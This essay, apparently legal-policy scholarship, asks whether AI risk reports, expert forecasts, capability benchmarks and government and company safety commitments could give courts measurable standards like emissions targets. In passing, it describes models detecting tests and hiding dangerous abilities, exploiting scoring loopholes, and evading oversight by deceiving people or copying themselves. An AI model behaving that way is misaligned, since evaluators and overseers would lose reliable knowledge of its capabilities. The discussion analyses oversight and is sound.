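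The panel calls the resulting difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they make major decisions about AI, but may get it too late to act. The European Court of Human Rights considered a slower version of this problem in the Terra dei Fuochi, where Italy had waited decades for certainty about toxic waste. Italy could have measured the dioxin in the soil, but much of the evidence about AI belongs to the companies that build it. The panel notes that government experts mainly receive the test results developers choose to share.

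#### How far the members agree

The report's disclaimer calls it "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Ressa went further at the United Nations briefing, calling the contents "the minimum we all agree on". A government's lawyer would rely on the disclaimer, because it means a judge can't tell whether all 40 members accept the passage on loss of control or only 25 do.

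The panel describes its task as documenting evidence, consensus and disagreements. The resolution doesn't mention disagreements and provides only for assessments that bring together and analyse existing research. Before the panel started work, the British representative had urged its members to agree on a procedure for managing differences of opinion and publish it. The preliminary report contains no such procedure, though it does record disagreement among economists, whose forecasts of AI's effect on growth span an order of magnitude. The report gives only one view on catastrophe, with no minority position for a court to weigh against that view.

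#### The missing probability

The UN panel warns in its executive summary that the gap between what AI can do and what people can manage "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". "May" could mean one chance in two or one in a million. The IPCC would have added a term such as "unlikely", which stands for a fixed range of probabilities. The UN panel has no such scale and gives no probability for any kind of catastrophe.

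Bengio told journalists that nobody knows how capable AI will be in two years, or even in six months. He said progress might stop next month or accelerate sharply as AI takes over more AI research, and called himself agnostic about when that might happen. He wants governments to prepare for every plausible scenario.

In the press release he said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI won't cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. That claim is weak on its own, since engineers can't guarantee that a reactor will never melt down either. The laboratory evidence makes it stronger by showing that one of the failures needed for a loss-of-control catastrophe does sometimes happen.

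When UN Secretary-General António Guterres received the report, he said that "we can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, *‘The science is here’*). His words come close to the Strasbourg test of what authorities knew or should have known. But he doesn't speak for any state, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the United Nations.

### The International AI Safety Report

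The other assessment began in November 2023, when governments at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, asked for a shared account of the science. Its first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), found that experts disagreed about the likelihood and timing of severe risks. Some thought such risks were decades away, while others expected severe dangers to public safety within a few years.

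*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers research published before December 2025. More than 100 experts contributed. Bengio chairs this project too. According to his website, its advisory panel includes one representative each from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The 29 countries include China but not the United States. The advisers gave "technical feedback only", and the writers had the final say.

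Outside academics, campaign groups and the main developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, commented on drafts. A company that had the chance to correct a draft will find it harder to dismiss the result, much as fossil fuel companies rarely challenge the IPCC in court.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They conclude that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. A government would probably quote the first half of that sentence to argue that the danger isn't imminent. The claimant could answer that "current" meant the systems of 2025. The UN panel, which used figures up to May 2026, doesn't repeat the finding that current systems lack these capabilities.

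Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. It remains hard to assess how much the difficulty of obtaining materials and equipment still holds people back.

The report's summary gives no probability for loss of control or for a biological attack, and it uses words such as "likely" without defining them. It says progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, but it doesn't rank these possibilities. The new edition includes forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, but they concern what AI will be able to do. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, notes the report's caution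 that expert views on the likelihood of losing control "vary widely".

In a foreword to the report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that the world's ways of managing AI risk suffer from "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a more recent research agenda from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, lists assessing loss-of-control risk among its priorities, which suggests that researchers are still working out how to do it.

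### Two assessments by overlapping groups

The UN panel's report and the Safety Report overlap a good deal, so a judge should give them less weight than two separate opinions, though a claimant might present them as independent confirmation of each other. Bengio leads or co-leads both. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The panel also cites the Safety Report for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma. The overlap doesn't make the findings wrong, and the other 37 members of the panel could have objected.

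The table compares them with the features that made the IPCC's reports so useful in court:

| Feature of the IPCC | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Governments help choose the experts | Yes, through the General Assembly | They choose advisers, not the writers |
| Governments approve the summary | No | No |
| Outside experts review the drafts | Wider consultation is still to come | Yes, including companies and campaign groups |
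| Authors assess the whole literature | Only the most pressing issues, and nothing military | Only risks from the most capable AI |
| Words for certainty have fixed meanings | No | Not in the summary |
| Findings include quantities that a judge can compare with a pledge | Test scores and market shares, but none for catastrophe | Measures of capability, but none for catastrophe in the summary |
| New editions appear regularly | Planned every year | Yes, in January 2025 and February 2026 |
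| States have agreed on a numerical goal | No | No |

Both groups report faster than the IPCC, which takes several years to produce a full report. They need to, because AI changes much faster than the climate. But the UN panel's future is less secure, because the General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms at the session that begins in September 2027, a few months after the panel's first comprehensive report is due.

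The Safety Report's lack of government approval probably matters more in Europe than in America, if Zhu and Fan are right about why judges trust the IPCC. The report's wide outside review brings it closer to what American courts want, but the US government has no representative on its advisory panel.

A government can also endorse findings by repeating them. The Australian Department of Industry's web page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), last updated in June 2026, says the experts found "increasing evidence that AI systems are creating real-world harms". An Australian claimant could quote this against the government, but it would help less in a claim about catastrophe, because the harms on the page are cyberattacks, misleading information and effects on jobs.

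### Asking experts for a probability

The simplest way to get a number is to ask people who know about AI. In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project in California, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They put three versions of a question about extinction to different groups:

| Question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean |
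|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that future AI advances will cause it? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| How likely is it that human inability to control future advanced AI will cause it? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| How likely is it that future AI advances will cause it within the next 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second question describes only one of the ways in which AI could cause the disaster in the first, so its probability can't be higher, but the median answer was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, which could explain part of the gap, but mentioning loss of control probably also made the disaster easier to imagine. These medians therefore aren't measurements in the sense that an atmospheric carbon dioxide concentration of 420 parts per million is.

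The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. The survey is also three years old, and the same researchers might give different answers now. In 2023 the best models correctly answered 36 per cent of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science. By 2026 they correctly answered around 95 per cent, according to the United Nations panel.

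#### A tournament in which nobody gave way

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more demanding method in 2022. It brought together 80 experts on various threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting political and economic events. They spent months exchanging arguments, and the organisers paid them for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. The median answers for the period up to 2100 were:

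| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts put the chance of extinction about eight times as high as the superforecasters did, and months of discussion did little to change either group's mind. Both had seen the same arguments, so the disagreement must come from a more basic difference, such as how much they trust theoretical arguments about unprecedented events.

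The groups' short-term forecasting records don't show whose estimate for 2100 to believe. When the institute checked the forecasts in 2025, AI systems had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by then and the AI experts 8.6 per cent, so both groups had badly underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so. But across all the short-term questions, the groups were about equally accurate, and people who had predicted well were neither more nor less worried about extinction.

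### Calculating the risk of misuse

For misuse, analysts can divide the risk into steps and estimate each one separately. This at least shows a judge where the number comes from. A simple model of AI-assisted bioterrorism needs four inputs. The figures below are invented to show how the calculation works:

1. Twenty groups in the world would like to cause mass death.
2. In any year, 5 per cent of them try to do so with a biological weapon, which makes one attempt a year.
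3. Without AI, an attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success. With AI, it has a 1 per cent chance, a rise of 0.9 percentage points.
4. A successful attack kills one million people.

The extra deaths that AI can be expected to cause each year are then

20 × 0.05 × 0.009 × 1,000,000 = 9,000

This is an average over many possible years. A million people would die in about one year in a hundred, and nobody would die in the others.

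The result may be much less precise than it looks. Suppose the analyst is 90 per cent sure that each input is within a factor of ten of the true value. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the result will be uncertain by a factor of about 100 in either direction, a range from 90 to 900,000 deaths a year. If a government had promised to keep the risk below 1,000 deaths a year, the government and its challengers could both use this model to argue that they were right.

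Real estimates face the same problem, since nobody has counted the groups or timed their progress. In a study published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, about epidemics that people cause by accident or on purpose. The median expert put the annual chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. That estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if an AI model could match a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. It fell to 0.4 per cent with safeguards, including mandatory checks on orders of synthetic DNA and stronger protection of the models.

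Most participants thought no model would match the virologists until after 2030, but when researchers ran the test with OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, it already matched them. The experts' own answers therefore implied that the higher risk applied now, at least if the test is a good guide to what a model can do for someone in a real laboratory. That condition is the weakest part of the argument, because a model that solves problems on paper can't grow a virus, and a novice may fail for reasons that no written test covers.

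### Measuring what models can do

Capability tests don't require guesses about terrorists, because anyone with access to a model can run them. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, has produced one of the best-known measures. METR gives a model tasks, mostly in programming, and records how long skilled people need for each. The model usually succeeds at short tasks and fails at long ones. METR fits a curve to the results to find the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it would succeed half the time.

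In the United Nations panel's version of METR's data, the time horizon of AI agents, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete measured by how long those tasks take people, doubled every 6.6 months until October 2024 and has doubled every 4.6 months since. The panel concludes that, if the trend continues, agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. A lawyer could easily mistake this trend for the kind of curve that climate claimants use.

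METR itself is more cautious. In November 2025 it estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a plausible range of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In March 2026 it corrected an assumption in its calculations, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and described the figures it published in June as not robust.

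The method becomes unreliable when a model solves nearly every task in the set. METR estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, which requires enough tasks that the model fails. With too few failures, the estimate depends on a few very long tasks and on the assumed shape of the success-rate curve beyond them. If two of those tasks are badly designed, the estimate can change by hours.

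Longer tasks would help, but someone has to pay experts to spend days on each one to measure how long it takes. Testers must also decide how to count a run in which the model exploits a loophole in the scoring instead of doing the work. Bengio and colleagues report that such exploits have become more common.

Even a perfect time horizon would measure useful work on computers, which is only loosely related to danger. For example, a model that saves a programmer a week of work could be useless to a terrorist.

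### Why these measures don't work like tonnes

#### A unit that adds up

Climate lawyers can add together carbon dioxide emissions from different countries, but they can't do the same with AI models' time horizons, the length of the tasks that models can complete. Two models that can each do four hours of work aren't equivalent to one that can do eight, and a country with twenty models isn't necessarily more dangerous than a country with one. Governments also can't divide the danger among themselves as they might divide a carbon budget, because a single model can be copied and used anywhere. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it for anyone to download.

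Computing power is the closest thing AI has to a unit like the tonne. The United Nations panel reports that the United States had 75 per cent of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters in 2025, and China 15 per cent. These shares can be added together, and inspectors could in principle check them. But the same amount of computing power doesn't always produce the same capability. Bengio and colleagues find that progress increasingly comes from refining a model after its initial training, so the size of the original training run is becoming a worse guide to what the finished model can do.

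The unit used to measure a pledge also has to stay useful for as long as the pledge lasts. A tonne will be the same amount in 2030 as it was in 1990, but AI tests become less informative as models improve. When models score around 95 per cent on GPQA Diamond, the test can barely distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. If a government had promised in 2023 to review any model that scored above 90 per cent, the promise would now cover most leading models, with no way to distinguish between them.

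#### A tested relation between the unit and harm

The IPCC can estimate how much warming 1,000 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide would cause, but nobody can do the same for the deaths that would follow if AI models scored ten points higher on a test of hacking skill. Researchers don't even know whether the number of victims would go up or down. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after it started using advanced models to look for weaknesses, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Criminals with the same models could have found the same bugs. Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

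Capabilities in biology are less evenly balanced between attack and defence than those in cybersecurity, because developing a vaccine takes months while patching a browser takes days. A claimant would therefore do better to start with biology. But capability tests don't measure whether anyone will want to attack, obtain the materials, avoid the police and succeed, all of which must happen for harm to occur.

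Tests may also mislead because some AI models can now detect when they are being tested. The United Nations panel warns that models might hide dangerous abilities, whether or not someone instructs them to. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, which engineers exposed by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. Researchers can likewise observe an AI model in ordinary use, but they can't safely test it by giving it a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe.

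#### A record of past events

Insurers can price house fires because houses burn down every day. AI hasn't caused a catastrophe, and that record is much less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose the chance of one had been the same in each of the four years since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If the chance had been 53 per cent a year, the world would still have had a 5 per cent chance of getting through all four years unharmed:

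(1 − 0.53)⁴ ≈ 0.05

Four years without a catastrophe can rule out only chances above about 53 per cent a year, by the usual statistical standard. Almost nobody believes the risk is anywhere near that high, but their reasons have to come from evidence other than this record. The years also aren't comparable, because AI systems in 2026 can do things that those in 2022 couldn't.

Data on less serious incidents could fill part of the gap. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, which are far more common than crashes. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep databases of AI incidents, and companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to report serious ones. These records could eventually show whether failures of control or attempted AI-assisted attacks are becoming more frequent. So far, the panel has described no common standard for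 collecting this information.

### What rough estimates are good for

Governments have used poor risk estimates before. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that put the chance of a reactor core melting at about one in 20,000 a year for each reactor. Few serious accidents had happened, so the analysts calculated the figure from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves and from rates of human error. Reviewers later found that the study greatly understated its uncertainty. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979, two months before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

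Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the study found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. A small leak and human error later caused the accident at Three Mile Island. The study's absolute risk estimate was unreliable, but its ranking of causes would have helped anyone who acted on it.

Estimates of AI risk can be useful in the same way. In the invented model of bioterrorism above, a safeguard that removes nine tenths of AI's contribution to an attacker's chance of success also removes nine tenths of the expected extra deaths, whether the model starts from 90 deaths or 900,000. The experts who expected safeguards to reduce the annual risk of a man-made epidemic from 1.5 to 0.4 per cent may have been wrong about both figures and still right that the safeguards are worth having. A judge deciding whether a government neglected an obvious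 precaution needs to compare the risk with and without it more than she needs to know the exact risk.

People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe should sometimes still agree on whether to act. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 comes to about one in 20,000 a year, and the AI experts' 3 per cent comes to about one in 2,600. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial dangers, generally treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year as intolerable for members of the public, and one below about one in a million as broadly acceptable. The experts' estimate is above the intolerable threshold. The superforecasters' falls between the two thresholds, where whoever creates the risk must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

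By that standard, the risk that the AI experts estimate is intolerable. The superforecasters' estimate is lower, but still about 50 times the level at which the regulator would no longer be concerned. Under either estimate, someone would have to reduce the risk.

This argument depends on taking the forecasts seriously. The British limits were written for factories and railways, where engineers can check many of their assumptions. A sceptic may think that a median forecast of 0.38 per cent means little more than "very unlikely". People find it hard to distinguish between very small probabilities, and a forecaster who believes the risk is one in a million may type 0.1 per cent because it looks small enough. If the true risk is one in a million, spread over the rest of the century, it is well below the level the regulator regards as acceptable.

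Estimates of biological misuse are harder for a sceptic to dismiss, because they don't depend on a machine escaping human control. Epidemics have killed millions of people, and a few groups have tried to use biological weapons. In the 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to produce anthrax and botulinum toxin and failed, although it had money and trained scientists. Analysts can study which of its technical problems a current AI model could have solved. Their findings wouldn't give a court a number comparable to the 25 per cent emissions cut by 2020, but they would be evidence about a specific danger, and a government's own experts could test them.

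## What governments have promised about AI, and what could measure it

In the French climate case, and probably in the Belgian one, judges took their percentage from a target politicians had adopted. A court hearing an AI case could try the same, because governments have made joint statements about the dangers of AI since 2023. The table shows what the four main texts contain. The three summit texts are political declarations, and the convention will bind only those who ratify it.

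| Text | Outcome | Date | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | To "ensure safety", with no measure of it | None, apart from another meeting in 2024 | Share research and develop national policies and testing tools |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | None | Proposals before the next summit, in France | Identify thresholds for severe risk |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | AI activities consistent with human rights | A first report within two years of joining | Assess and reduce risks, and consider bans |
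| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | None on safety | None | Take note of voluntary initiatives |

### The summit declarations

At the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The countries included the United States and China, as well as the Netherlands and Switzerland, which have both lost climate cases. The governments were worried about misuse and "unintended issues of control", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

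Their promises were much vaguer. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks, and to develop policies that could differ from country to country. The description of the danger would therefore help a claimant more than the promises would. After November 2023 no Dutch minister could plausibly claim that the government was unaware of catastrophic AI risk, although the word "potential" does not indicate how probable the harm is.

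#### The promise of thresholds

Six months later, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative made a more specific promise in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China was not among them this time. They planned to work with companies, researchers and campaign groups to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model (one of the most capable) "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations".

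The ministers gave two examples of abilities that could pose such a risk. A model might meaningfully help a group trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

A threshold like this marks the point at which safeguards become necessary. It doesn't set how strong they must be or how much risk may remain once they are in place. Even if the governments had agreed on thresholds, a court would have needed another source to determine both.

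The wording is also tentative. The ministers "plan to collaborate", with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the summit in France. The British government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, was firmer, saying that nations had "signed up to developing proposals". A British claimant could quote the press release against a minister who called the statement a mere hope.

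#### Whether governments kept it

The closing statement of the French summit, held in Paris in February 2025, contained no thresholds, and the United States and the United Kingdom didn't sign it. Preparatory work had included a 2024 public consultation on risk thresholds by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Governments may also have exchanged drafts in private, which would arguably be enough to keep a promise to develop proposals. But the summits have not produced a common threshold.

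Companies did more than governments. At the Seoul summit, sixteen of them promised to publish their own thresholds before the Paris summit, and several did. As a result, most of the thresholds in use today come from the companies whose models they are meant to restrict.

The Seoul undertaking is still the easiest summit promise for a court to check, because it specified what governments would produce and by when. A judge could ask the government for the proposals it had developed by February 2025. If there were none, she could find that it had not done what it planned, but she couldn't infer from this how much protection people should have had.

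#### New Delhi

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "risk". On safety, the participants recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and noted that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important. The published list has 89 endorsers, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91.

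Government support for the emissions range in Urgenda grew stronger over the years. A court reading the AI declarations in order would instead see governments acknowledge a catastrophic danger, promise to define it, and then stop mentioning it. A government's lawyer could argue that states had considered common thresholds and lost interest.

That argument goes too far, because the New Delhi text withdraws nothing from the earlier ones and New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration as late as October 2024. A text for about ninety endorsers was also bound to be blander than one for 28 countries. But a claimant in an AI case can't show the kind of growing agreement on a figure that helped Urgenda.

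### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Unlike the summit texts, it is a treaty, but it is not yet in force. Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify it first.

By late October 2026 only the EU had ratified the convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention needs four more ratifications, including three from member states of the Council of Europe, which the EU is not. A waiting period of at least three months then applies, so the convention can't enter into force before February 2027. A Council of Europe leaflet nevertheless describes it as a "global framework in place". The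 leaflet counts 21 signatories, including every member of the G7 group of large economies, though France, Germany and Italy take part only through the EU.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. Signing does have a small legal effect, since the law of treaties bars a signatory from acting in a way that would defeat the treaty's purpose. That rule could stop a state from sabotaging the convention, but it would hardly oblige the state to start testing AI models.

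#### What it would require

Article 16 obliges each party to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights. The party's measures must take account of how severe and how probable the harm is and, where appropriate, require tests before a system's first use. Each party must also consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban. These duties resemble what the European Court of Human Rights ordered Italy to do about toxic waste in Cannavacciuolo, and a judge could check compliance with most of them without relying on a number.

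Druzin and colleagues object that the convention does not specifically address the risk of human extinction. They are right about the wording, and they quote the convention's explanatory report, according to which the drafters "purposefully" kept the principles very general. But a catastrophe that killed millions of people would plainly affect the right to life, so the general duty to assess severe risks ought to cover it.

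The convention's exceptions are a bigger problem. It doesn't cover national defence, and parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. A developer could lose control of a model before releasing it, so a claimant might have to prove that the tests were dangerous before she could rely on the duty to assess the danger.

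States may also choose how to deal with private companies, which build the most capable models. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them directly, and Ukraine has declared that it will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will apply the convention mainly through its AI Act.

### What the companies promised at the White House

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The commitments in it are the companies' own, despite the president's signature, and no government promises a level of safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

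Under the White House AI accord, each company is to monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check those controls. It is also to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The auditors are to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

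However, the company decides what it intends, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak filter works as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't set up a common auditor or specify a single testing method, so two companies could both pass audits that measured different things.

Anyone can at least check whether a company has hired an auditor and set up the committee. The signatories also called these controls "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone" and accepted that writing them into law might make sense. If the US government later argued in court that outside audits were pointless or impractical, its opponent could quote a text the president had signed.

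In a separate US scheme, an executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to advanced models for a month before release, instead of the 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A court could use the one-month figure to check compliance, although it limits only the time for testing, not the danger. The scheme is also voluntary, and the framework behind it was still secret three months later, so citizens couldn't hold the government to its rules. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which a group of AI policy advocates sent to the president on 9 September, asked him to publish the framework.

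### Laws and company policies a court might borrow

Laws and company policies are more precise than the declarations. They differ in what triggers extra duties and in how large a disaster they have in view:

| Source | What triggers extra duties | Harm in view | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ computing operations in training, or a decision by the European Commission | Significant effects on health, safety, rights or society | EU legislators; the Commission can adjust the computing figure |
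| SB 53 (California) | More than 10²⁶ operations, with further duties for developers that earn over $500 million a year | Over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident | California's legislature |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's judgement of what a model can do | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | OpenAI |
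| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, level CB-2 | Anthropic's judgement of what a model can do | Far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Anthropic |

An attack that killed 200 people would meet California's definition of a catastrophe but would be too small to meet OpenAI's. A court that adopted one of these definitions would therefore be choosing how many deaths make a catastrophe.

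#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that the models' advanced capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

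The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. Following it is voluntary, but companies that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the law. Its safety chapter lists four risks that developers must always examine:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

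Druzin and colleagues write that the Act doesn't directly confront human extinction. That is true of the Act's duties, but a developer that follows the code has to consider how people might lose the ability to direct or shut down its model, which is one way extinction could happen.

Under the code, the developer divides each risk into tiers, usually according to what a model can do, and decides which tiers are acceptable. It must explain its choice and can't release a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. The EU requires developers to set a limit but doesn't tell them what it should be, whereas regulators set the limit for lead in drinking water themselves.

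The Act is therefore most useful for checking compliance. A regulator can ask whether the developer did the tests, wrote down its limit and kept to it. The computing threshold is also easy to check, but it only determines which models the duties cover. Two models above it may pose very different dangers. The Act also gives the Commission most of the responsibility for supervising these models, so a national government sued over them could reply that the Commission holds the power.

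#### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of the size given in the table. The definition covers only three ways this could happen: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

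SB 53's definition covers most of what this literature means by AI catastrophe, and unlike the summit declarations it contains numbers. But these measure only the size of the disaster. If one model has a one in a hundred chance of contributing to 60 deaths and another has a one in a million chance, a judge still has to decide whether each risk is "material", and the law sets no probability threshold for that decision.

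Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and what thresholds they use. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. As in Europe, developers set their own thresholds. A developer that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and explain the changes within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see when it has lowered its standards.

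In a lawsuit against a government, the law would mainly help show that the danger is real enough for a legislature to act on. A European judge could cite it as one example of responsible practice, but a single American state's law is far from the "common ground" among countries that the Dutch Supreme Court relied on in Urgenda.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

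Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers, but reserved its full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. A company may cross a capability threshold if it takes extra precautions. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" needs them during development as well. To show that anyone was in danger, a claimant would therefore need evidence that the safeguards were too weak, as well as proof that a government had allowed a "Critical" model onto the market.

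Anthropic uses two levels to classify models by how they could help people get chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain known types of weapon. CB-2 covers models that could help with new weapons capable of much more damage. The company's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) reports that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

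Both statements can be true, since a model may help experts do what they could nearly do already but not enable them to invent a worse weapon. But it takes judgement to say where one kind of help ends and the other begins, and Anthropic made that judgement about its own product.

#### Who checks, and who can change the rules

A court would give more weight to these judgements if someone independent had confirmed them. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models before release, but they depend largely on agreements with the developers. In its July report, the United Nations panel calls the institutions needed for independent assessments "embryonic" and finds that most countries, including many advanced ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. A Swiss or Dutch court might struggle to find an expert who had examined the model and didn't work for its developer.

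Without outside checks, a judge has reason to doubt a developer's statement that its model is below a threshold, because that classification saves the developer money and time. A statement that the model is above the threshold is more believable because the developer accepts extra costs by making it. It isn't a pure admission against interest, since calling a product dangerously powerful can also be good advertising. OpenAI's announcement is still strong evidence that, from September 2026, a government knew or should have known about a serious cyber risk.

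The thresholds are much weaker as a measure of the protection people are owed, because the companies can rewrite them. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, say so publicly and judge that its decision doesn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. A competitor's bad behavior doesn't reduce people's right to life, even if a company understandably wants this option for fear of losing business to a careless rival.

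A government could partly solve this by copying a company's definition, as it stood on a particular date, into law, as legislators often do with technical standards. It might promise, for example, that no model above the "Critical" threshold in that version would go on sale until a public institute had tested its safeguards. A court could enforce the promise even if the company later changed its policy. Somebody would still have to update the definition as attackers and defences improved.

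### A yearly accident frequency, as in nuclear safety

Unlike the AI laws, nuclear safety rules put a number on how often a disaster may happen. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that a person living near a reactor should face a risk of sudden death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1 per cent of their risk from all other accidents. Americans had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit came to 5 in 10 million a year. Choosing 0.1 per cent was a policy decision, much like choosing a temperature limit.

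Engineers can't easily measure a risk that small, so they also assess the risk of an earlier stage of the accident. The commission uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 a year for core damage, in which the fuel in a reactor overheats and may melt. If each of the roughly 400 reactors operating worldwide only just met that benchmark, the world could expect a core damage accident about every 25 years.

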